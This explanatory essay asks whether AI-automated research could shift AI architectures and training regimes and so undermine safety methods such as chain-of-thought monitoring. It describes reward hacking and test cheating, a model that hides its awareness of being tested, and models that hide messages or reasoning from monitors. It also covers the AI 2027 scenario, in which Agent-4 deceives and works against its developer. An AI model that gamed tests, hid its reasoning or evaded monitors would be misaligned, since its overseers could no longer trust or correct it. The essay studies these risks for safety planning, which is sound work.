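# Could AI-automated research change the AI paradigm, and must alignment work keep up?

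## Automated AI research and why it could unsettle safety plans

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI by finding ideas for better models, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Leading AI companies already hand much of this work to their own models. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both published accounts of their progress. Both also describe a possible end point, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), at which one generation of models designs and builds the next without human help. Neither company claims to have reached it.

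Automated AI research is a worry for AI safety because of its direction as well as its speed. Researchers developed most current methods for checking and controlling AI on large language models. Automated research might replace these models with systems that work or learn quite differently, and might do so just as companies are handing safety research over to AI too.

### Language models and how they learn

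A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that might come next. To write, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. It produces chat answers, computer code and experiment plans this way. A model with tools that let it run the code it writes and read the results is called an agent. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help.

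The probabilities depend on the model's weights, many billions of numbers that a learning algorithm sets rather than a person. The algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them in two broad phases. During the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text from websites, books and code. At each point the algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues text, so it could easily follow a question with another question.

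Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, which trains the model to produce text resembling existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, some procedure scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a program that runs tests on code, or from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. This process favours whatever scores well, which can include behaviour nobody wanted. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 455* that cheating is sometimes the best way to pass even carefully built tests, in which case the training teaches the model to cheat.

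Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and coding, where a program can score the results. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example.

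Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". A model's training regime is the whole sequence of data, objectives and learning algorithms that sets its weights. Recent regimes also teach models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People and automated monitors can read this text.

A model's architecture is the design of its computation, meaning what connects to what and how information flows. Nearly all well-known language models use the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position collect information from the positions before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "Maria dropped the cup and it broke", the vector for "it" can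 draw on the vector for "cup". An ordinary neural network then reworks the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final position. The number of layers is fixed, so a calculation that needs more steps than one pass allows has to be spread over many tokens. This is one reason a written chain of thought can inform a reader about how the model reached its answer.

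### What alignment research is for

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even in unforeseen situations and when nobody is watching. It also aims to find out whether a given system does so, which is often harder. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026), a position paper from the research programme MATS, includes several lines of work in alignment research. Work on oversight and honesty deals with capable systems that could exploit weak supervision, for instance by producing false but convincing results. Robustness means predictable behaviour in new situations. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, in its weights and vectors.

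Watching behaviour alone is a poor test, because a model that recognises it is being tested can behave well until the test ends. Lermen cites Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The company's probes of internal activity found signs in 29% of test transcripts that the model had recognised it was being tested, but the model wrote this in only about 1% of them. Each probe reads specific vectors in one model, so someone has to build and check it for that model.

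### The stages of AI research

Suppose a team wants its models to handle very long documents better. Someone first has to decide that this question deserves the team's time and computing power. The team then designs experiments, choosing which changes to try, how small a model to test them on, and what result would count as success. It writes the code, runs the training jobs on large clusters of chips, and interprets the results, which includes deciding whether to believe them. People go back and forth between these stages many times.

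"Automating" a stage can mean quite different things. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, splits the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI's staff call the ratings subjective and add that future AI systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

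Automation of AI research has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. Human review of the extra code has also become a new bottleneck.

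Running experiments involves a lot of debugging, and agents do well at that too. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have seen attendance fall during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

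Automating experimental design means giving an agent a goal and letting it work out the hypotheses and tests. Anthropic has demonstrated this on a safety problem, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. If interpretation were automated too, the agent would also interpret the results and decide when to abandon an approach. Evidence from outside Anthropic is less favourable here. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents did all the engineering for two research projects without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

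People still choose the research questions. If this stage were fully automated, AI systems would set the research agenda and people could at most veto it. Anthropic says people are still better at research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by type of work, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

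### How far the laboratories say they have got

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of building an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company declared the first goal met, based on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, a person still chooses and frames the task. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention.

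By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, this ratio measures how much work people hand over and does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. The company's goal for 2028 is an automated researcher that works on both capabilities and alignment under human supervision. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has spoken of a whole research laboratory inside a data centre.

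An example from July 2026 illustrates what a claim of automated AI research can involve. OpenAI had just released the GPT-5.6 family and announced that Sol, the largest model, had post-trained Luna, the smallest, on its own. A researcher had given Sol a loosely worded request to find suitable training settings, pick the chips, launch the training script and check that everything ran. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a more modest account that her colleague Jason Liu gave later. Most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the training. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, which he still considered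 "a huge deal".

That did save skilled labour, but people had already worked out the recipe. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the 81-page safety document that accompanies the release, does not mention the episode. In it, OpenAI concludes that none of the three models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Anthropic has no comparable deadline, but its safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for meeting it: the company must observe or expect capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from automation rather than, say, more chips. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a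 factor of two.

By November that position had changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent months inside the company and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company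 had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the expected course of the company's research.

In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. He bases the estimate mainly on public results in coding and engineering. He does not think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he argues that it may not have to, because most progress in the field comes from scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and repairing it. Clark helps run a company that is trying to automate this work, so he sees it up close but also has a stake in the outcome.

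### The argument in outline

If automated research only produced better versions of today's models sooner, safety researchers would have less time but would at least know what kind of system they were dealing with. But Clark suggests that as AI systems set more of the research agenda for their own training, training methods might change substantially, and people might lack the intuitions and theory to understand the result. Lermen warns that oversight methods that rely on a readable chain of thought may not apply to future systems. OpenAI hopes that its automated researcher will also do alignment research, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Together, these concerns form a six-step argument.

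1. AI systems will soon do most AI research, including the choice of questions and the interpretation of results.

2. This will speed up algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same computing power through better methods. Each improved model will also be a better researcher, so the gains may feed on themselves.

3. The faster progress will include paradigm changes: new architectures or training regimes that developers could not have reached by tuning the old design.

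4. Such changes will weaken existing safety techniques and the evidence that supports them. A monitor that reads the chain of thought, for example, loses its material if a new model reasons in vectors instead of text, and good test results for the old design are weaker evidence about the new one.

5. The changes will arrive during the handover, the period in which companies give AI systems most of the work of alignment research, including work on those systems' own successors.

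6. The alignment work that AI systems take over must therefore follow the changes. For each new design, those systems will have to repair or replace the safety techniques and gather fresh evidence, quickly enough that the results are ready before people come to depend on the new models.

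## What counts as a change of paradigm in AI

The third step of the argument is a prediction that the AI paradigm will change, but people use the word "paradigm" for very different things. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paradigms are symbolic AI (programs that follow hand-written rules), classical statistical learning and deep learning, so all current language models belong to the same one. The Japanese company Sakana AI (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the current paradigm is scaling the transformer with more data and computing power. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish two paradigms among transformers alone. In the older one, developers pretrained a model and then trained it on human feedback. In the newer one, reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought before answering. A sceptic who thinks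 human-level AI needs a new paradigm and a forecaster who thinks the field has just had one may therefore agree on the facts and only define the word differently.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats a change of paradigm as a matter of degree. It places AI systems on a family tree and considers how far back a future system's last common ancestor with today's chatbots lies. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first human-level systems may come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects them to combine deep learning with something else. The tree makes such disagreements easier to locate, but it doesn't show which branchings would matter for safety.

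### Kuhn's idea, and how much of it fits engineering

The term "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used it loosely, and a Routledge encyclopedia entry separates three senses, two of which matter here. In the narrow sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, a paradigm is an exemplar, a piece of research so successful that others model their work on it. Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry is one of Kuhn's examples. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and it sets the standard for judging solutions. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments and values.

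According to Kuhn, scientists mostly do "normal science", in which they solve puzzles inside the paradigm without questioning its foundations. At first, they ignore or explain away results that do not fit, called anomalies. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, which may end in a revolution when a rival paradigm takes over. The new paradigm solves more puzzles overall, but may leave unexplained a few things that the old one explained, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. The two paradigms may also be "incommensurable", meaning that they share no common measure, because each has its own standards for a good solution.

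Much of Kuhn's theory fits AI. The 2017 transformer works as an exemplar because later teams started from it, adjusted it and compared their results with it. Most work on language models since then resembles normal science. Kuhn-loss also has a counterpart in AI, and it is probably the most useful part of the theory for safety. A new design can be better at nearly everything and still deprive developers of something they had, such as a readable record of the model's reasoning.

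Other parts of Kuhn's account fit AI badly. Kuhn wrote about the natural sciences, which aim to explain the world, while AI companies want systems that work. They can switch to a new design without a crisis, simply because it is cheaper or faster. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi proposed a separate notion of technological paradigms. STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* summarises his account, in which technical progress comes from technical and economic factors acting together. Engineers also have a common measure for comparing the capability of two designs, which is how much computing power each needs to reach the same result. They have no comparable measure for safety evidence, because a test that predicts behaviour well in one design may predict it badly in another.

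Some authors hold AI to Kuhn's full standard. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) counts a conceptual revolution as a paradigm shift, but not a clever optimisation. That standard is reasonable for asking whether AI can do great science, but it is too strict for safety planning, because a monitoring tool can stop working after a change that adds nothing to our understanding of intelligence.

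### Two tests

The technical test has two parts, reach and scaling. A change meets the reach test if developers could not have arrived at the new design by tuning the old one or rearranging its parts. Changing the number of layers is tuning, but adding an operation that the old architecture lacked, or a training signal that the old regime could not accommodate, goes beyond tuning. The new element does not have to be a new idea and may come from elsewhere.

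Reach is partly a matter of judgement, so where it leaves doubt about whether a change counts as a new paradigm, it helps to look at how the change's benefit scales with computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare two methods using a function f(C). If the old method uses computing power C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C). A constant f means that the new method reduces the computing power needed by the same factor at every scale, while an f that grows with C means that the factor increases with scale.

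Power laws, which describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls with training compute, show why it matters whether a new method's advantage grows with scale. Suppose the old method has loss E + a/C^α and the new one E + b/C^β, where E is a floor that neither can get below. The new method then matches the loss the old one reaches with compute C while using f(C) times less compute, where f(C) = k · C^(1 − α/β) and k is a constant. If α and β are equal, f is constant, and a few ordinary improvements to the old method could close the gap. If β is larger, f grows with compute, so no fixed set of constant-factor improvements to the old method can match the new one indefinitely. A larger exponent is therefore good evidence that ordinary improvements to the old method could not have achieved what the new design does.

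Under the safety-relative test, a change counts if it removes an assumption that a particular safety technique depends on. The technique has to be named because the same change can ruin one technique and leave another unaffected. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) shows why this second test is needed. The paper bases its plans on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue, and it cites Kuhn and defines the paradigm through scaling, learning and search, and algorithmic innovation. This definition is so broad that a model could stop reasoning in readable text and still fall within the paradigm.

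### Past and proposed changes

Applied to seven cases, the tests often give different answers.

| Change | Out of reach of tuning the old design? | Removes a safety assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Yes | Hardly any at the time |
| Training on human feedback | Borderline | In part, for reading a model's stated reasoning |
| Reasoning models | Yes | Yes, for chain-of-thought monitoring |
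| Mixture-of-experts layers | No | Hardly any |
| Linear attention | Yes | Only for tools that inspect attention |
| Latent reasoning | No, in its present form | Yes, for chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Weights that keep updating in use | Yes | Yes, for tests run before release |

**Recurrent networks to transformers.** Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, above all the LSTM, which reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes and found different scaling exponents. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times. That figure is rough because the models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, but the widening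 of the gap was measured directly. When the same team removed four of the standard improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer, the exponent hardly changed.

The switch from recurrent networks to transformers did little harm to safety research, because few safety techniques for language models existed that it could make obsolete. Safety researchers now even rely on an assumption that the switch made possible. As Korbak and colleagues explain, a sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the text that the model writes. A recurrent network can, at least in principle, keep calculating in its memory without writing anything.

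**Training on human feedback.** Human feedback added a new training signal, a person's verdict on a whole answer, which next-token prediction doesn't use. But the architecture stayed the same, and developers could have got some of the same improvement by continuing ordinary training on well-written answers. Korbak and colleagues note that when a model trained on human feedback writes out its reasoning on request, training pushes that text to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the model writes. This makes the text less trustworthy as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

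**Reasoning models.** The new signal here is a score for the final answer, regardless of how the model reached it. The architecture is again unchanged, but developers gained another quantity to scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews studies that find fairly smooth gains from spending more compute while a model answers. A participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as a sign that the leading companies are not too locked into one paradigm to innovate when returns from existing methods diminish.

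This change gave safety monitors a chain of thought to read, but it also made it less safe to assume that the text would stay readable. Because training does not score the chain of thought directly, it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave, and monitors can look for these. Previously, though, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged, which helped keep its text legible. Korbak and colleagues warn that models rewarded only for outcomes can drift away from readable English.

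A mixture-of-experts layer holds many copies of the ordinary neural network inside a transformer layer, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The router is a new part, so reach alone might leave some doubt about whether this is a change of paradigm. But Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on earlier literature, put the gain at about a factor of two and treat it as constant across scales. Ordinary tuning could match that. The model also still writes its reasoning in tokens that a monitor can read.

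**Linear attention.** Standard attention compares each position in a text with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. No setting of standard attention produces this. Linear attention does not necessarily make loss fall faster with training compute, and variants may well differ in this respect. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would need almost no change, but a tool that examines attention weights to see which earlier words influenced a token would have to be replaced.

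In **latent reasoning**, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This requires rearranging one connection, and researchers can add it to an existing transformer by further training. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studied two such models built on a Llama model with a billion parameters. The models answered about 56% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 62% for a version with a written chain of thought and about 26% for one with no intermediate reasoning. These results do not suggest a better scaling exponent, although models this small cannot rule one out.

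This small edit leaves a chain-of-thought monitor with nothing to read, but other techniques may still work. Ferreira and colleagues trained their models to rely on hints, in the form of an added sentence in which a user suggests the correct answer, and checked whether monitors could tell when the hint had changed the model's response. The most consistent monitor was a probe that reads the model's internal vectors as it answers, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning could match the probe in mathematics, where a mismatch between the written steps and the answer reveals the hint's influence. The experiment covers one fairly harmless behaviour, so it is weak evidence about a model that is trying to deceive, but it shows why the safety-relative test needs a named technique.

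A model that learned continuously from its users would be a real change of training regime, because developers normally finish training a model and freeze its weights before releasing it. Nearly every test they run before release assumes that people will use the weights that were tested, which would no longer be true. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that can adjust its own weights. The hard part is finding which of 27 billion parameters to change. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models made better repairs. Downes thinks people might one day cite the paper as a turning point, but repairing deliberate damage is still some way from learning continuously from users.

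### Efficiency gains, capability jumps and better tools

A large efficiency gain is easy to mistake for a paradigm change, since even the transformer can be expressed as an efficiency gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer reduced the compute needed roughly sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of the field's usual progress. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is far higher, at 77-fold, though the gap is less surprising if the reduction depends on scale. On a chart of efficiency over time, a new architecture would look the same as two years of small improvements.

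Scaling is also an unreliable test without reach. Around 2022, developers learned that they had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The better balance, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, saves more compute at larger sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold saving to it by 2023. But it does not count as a change of paradigm, because it only tunes how developers divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text.

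A jump in capability is different from a change of paradigm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists as separate assumptions that the current paradigm will continue and that there will be no large jumps in capability, and either could fail while the other holds. For example, more compute might produce a sudden gain in an unchanged design, while a new design may look worse at first. Sakana AI expects this of the alternatives it is searching for, and points out that neural networks existed for decades before they overtook other methods across many fields in the mid-2010s.

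The last source of confusion is whether better tools around an unchanged model count as a new paradigm. The Manifold forecasting question *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* excludes smarter models but would accept an interface for autonomous agents. Google DeepMind's paper counts tool use and agents as part of the current paradigm. They also fall within it under the technical test, because neither the architecture nor the training regime has changed. Tools can still matter for safety, because a filter that checks only a chatbot's answers will miss what the same model does once it can run code.

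From here on, a paradigm change means a change of architecture or training regime that developers could not have reached by tuning the old design or rearranging its parts. A change is safety-relevant for a named technique if it removes an assumption that technique depends on. Linear attention can be a paradigm change with little relevance to safety. Latent reasoning is highly relevant to chain-of-thought monitoring, though it is not a paradigm change. Automated research could therefore undermine a safety technique, as the fourth step of the argument predicts, even without the paradigm changes of the third step.

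## How scenario forecasts depict methods invented by AI

The most detailed descriptions of AI systems inventing new architectures and training regimes come from scenario forecasts, which are stories about the future meant to fit current evidence. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its models take over its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

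It makes sense to read such a scenario as a thought experiment. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explains that he and his co-authors tried to get the broad points right, such as the timing and shape of progress, and then filled in many details that were each unlikely. He recalls putting a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals that the story's AI systems develop.

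The authors also tried not to make the story too ordinary. Suppose a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A forecaster who always wrote down each month's most likely outcome would never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The invention of an important new method is plausibly an event of this kind. A scenario that includes one is therefore weak evidence that the particular method it describes will be invented, but it can show how a new method might arise and what would follow.

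### The sequence of models in *AI 2027*

The story tracks the speed of research with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, and it counts "paradigm shifts", such as the move from game-playing agents to language models, as algorithmic progress. It leaves out gains from extra chips, which the authors credit with about half of current progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes total progress only about five times faster.

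| Date in the story | Model | New method | Who develops it | Multiplier with this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | None | – | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Near-continuous training | Staff, with help from Agent-1 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Latent reasoning and memory; iterated distillation and amplification | Staff, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 | 4, then 10 by June |
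| September 2027 | Agent-4 | More efficient learning algorithms | Mostly copies of Agent-3 | 50 |
| November 2027, in one ending | Agent-5 | Weights partly rewritten as code | Agent-4 | – |

A multiplier describes the relative speed of progress, which can still run into limits. In the authors' example, the cost of training a given model had been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the researchers ran into the same limits that people would otherwise have reached years later. The example leaves open whether multipliers this large are plausible.

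OpenBrain never really finishes training Agent-2. Its staff collect synthetic data, pay people to record themselves doing long tasks, and run reinforcement learning on a growing set of games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day they update the weights, using data that the previous day's version generated. This is less radical than a model that learns separately from each of its users, because the company still controls the updates. But a safety team that took a week to test the model would be reporting on a version several updates old.

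At this point people still direct the research. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste is only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist's. AI 2027 counts having "inklings of potential new paradigms" as part of research taste.

### Latent reasoning and memory

In March 2027, copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One combines latent reasoning, called "neuralese" in the scenario, with a latent long-term memory.

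In a standard transformer, information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but not from higher layers back to lower ones. When the model processes the eleventh token, its fifth layer can use the fourth layer's output for the first ten tokens, but not the fiftieth layer's. Results from higher layers can reach lower ones only if the model writes a token, which it then reads as its next input.

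A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information, about the size of a single number in the model's calculations. The model computes that choice from a vector of thousands of such numbers. If the vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. The model would have to write several pages of text to convey that many bits.

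Latent reasoning removes the bottleneck by feeding the vector itself back into the early layers. *AI 2027* puts the possible gain at more than 1,000 times. This figure compares maximum capacities. Most tokens convey far less than 16.6 bits because text is fairly predictable, and a trained model might use only a small part of a vector's capacity. *AI 2027* compares a model without latent reasoning to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. The analogy helps explain why the authors expect the change to matter, though a transformer's attention lets it look back at some of its earlier intermediate work.

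Agent-3's long-term memory works on the same principle, storing bundles of vectors instead of the text files in which earlier agents kept notes. Some memory banks serve a single task, and others are shared by every agent in a company or every agent doing a certain job. To follow the model's reasoning, researchers must ask it to translate the vectors or try to decode them with limited interpretability tools.

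Latent reasoning existed before Agent-2. Researchers at Meta built a version of it in a 2024 paper, and the scenario reproduces a figure from that paper. OpenBrain makes this known idea worth using in a leading model, which would be commercially important but involves little conceptual novelty.

"AI 2027" also tries to explain why the leading companies had not adopted latent reasoning by 2025. Its guess is that the gain was too small to justify the less efficient training. During pretraining the whole text is known in advance, so a transformer can learn from every position in "This is an example" at once. With latent reasoning, the input for "is" includes a vector that the model produces only after it has processed "This". The model then has to process the positions one after another, which leaves much of the hardware idle. The scenario suspects that the benefits in post-training were limited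 partly because post-training was still a small share of training. It forecasts that by April 2027 better techniques and a larger share of post-training would make latent reasoning worth adopting.

Their caution about the size of the gain fits the results for the small Llama-based models that Ferreira and colleagues studied, in which latent reasoning did slightly worse at school mathematics than a written chain of thought. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists arguments for and against the change. In its favor, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful in the limit, and training might find good step-by-step algorithms more directly if the model did not have to put them into words. Against it, no latent-reasoning model worked at scale when the list was written, despite considerable effort, and large recurrent models have to trade depth of reasoning against speed of response.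 The list also includes the safety value of a readable chain of thought, which a company might or might not weigh heavily.

*AI 2027* describes two alternatives in case latent reasoning does not arrive. Models might learn to reason in an artificial language that is more compact than English and hard for people to follow. Or companies might train the English chain of thought to look good, so that models become skilled at passing each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. But *AI 2027* also acknowledges that the first systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

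That is a large concession, because much of the rest of the scenario depends on people being unable to read their models' reasoning. If Agent-4 had to plan its deception in English, its monitors would have a good chance of catching it much earlier.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

OpenBrain's other breakthrough in March 2027 is a better way for a model to learn from the work it spends the most computing power on. The method, called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), repeats two steps. Developers start with a model, M₀, and amplify it by spending more computing power on each problem. They might let it think for longer, run many copies in parallel, give it tools, and keep only the best results. The amplified system is written Amp(M₀). Because it is slow and uses so much computing power, the developers then distill it by training a new model, M₁, to get the same results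 quickly and with less computing power. They then amplify M₁ and repeat the process.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts at each problem, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If a program can pick out the correct attempts, developers can train the model on them, and it will solve more of these problems on the first attempt. The next round of training can use harder problems.

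The whole gain in this example depends on the program that checks the answers. Without it, choosing one of the hundred attempts at random would still give a success rate of 5%. According to the scenario, this is why early versions of IDA had worked mainly on mathematics and coding. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go at a superhuman level in a similar way, with a search through possible moves as the amplification and reinforcement learning as the distillation. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo did not need people to judge its play.

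This idea is also old. In the story, models in 2027 become good enough at judging less clear-cut matters, such as the quality of a piece of work, for OpenBrain to use IDA on many more tasks. This is a stronger assumption than that the method exists. If an impressive but wrong answer can fool the judge, its mistakes will pass to the next model, and then to the one after that. Something similar happens in the story, where Agent-3 becomes honest about whatever the training process can verify, but elsewhere learns to produce what looks good to OpenBrain.

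The two breakthroughs turn Agent-3 into a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier rises only to 4, because extra coding labour has diminishing returns and other parts of research become the bottleneck. OpenBrain then uses the new coders to build training environments for the skills Agent-3 lacks. These give a thousand copies a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research problems, and score them higher for more impressive progress. By June the multiplier is 10, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute much.

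### From Agent-4 to a new paradigm

By September, copies of Agent-3 have found learning algorithms that greatly reduce the gap between AI and human learning. The resulting Agent-4 is still about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain, but each copy is better at AI research than any person. It has the same pretraining setup and kind of latent reasoning and memory as Agent-3, but its post-training uses new environments and new algorithms that let it learn more from less data and generalise further.

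At the start of 2027, the scenario's agents need about as much data to learn something as the models of 2025 did, yet by the end of the year their successors learn more efficiently than people. In an online discussion, a reader doubted this and wanted to bet that agents with this weakness couldn't design successors without it. One author confirmed that this was the intended order of events. The disagreement matters beyond this story because a research agent that needs a lot of data to learn might be fine at improving designs for which there is plenty of data but much worse at exploring an unfamiliar one.

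In the scenario, Agent-4 raises the multiplier on algorithmic progress to 50, so OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress every week. At that rate, OpenBrain should soon reach the limits of the "Agent-4 paradigm". Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is supposed to have a substantially different architecture, "arguably a completely new paradigm", although it still involves neural networks.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. Agent-4 uses interpretability research to redesign itself. It runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks until it understands how they work, then uses that knowledge to write more efficient algorithms for tasks such as recognising images. It finds which techniques still work on larger networks and applies them to its own circuits. The result is something between a neural network and an ordinary computer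 program, with many of the weights rewritten as code that is readable but very long and arcane.

The authors give two reasons why this might make a model more capable. First, gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, improves a network through many small changes, so it can get stuck with a mediocre design when a much better one would require a large change. A designer who understood the network could make that change directly. Second, networks often learn a patchwork of special rules where a general procedure would work better. For example, a language model is much worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator, but someone who understood the model well enough could build an exact calculator into it.

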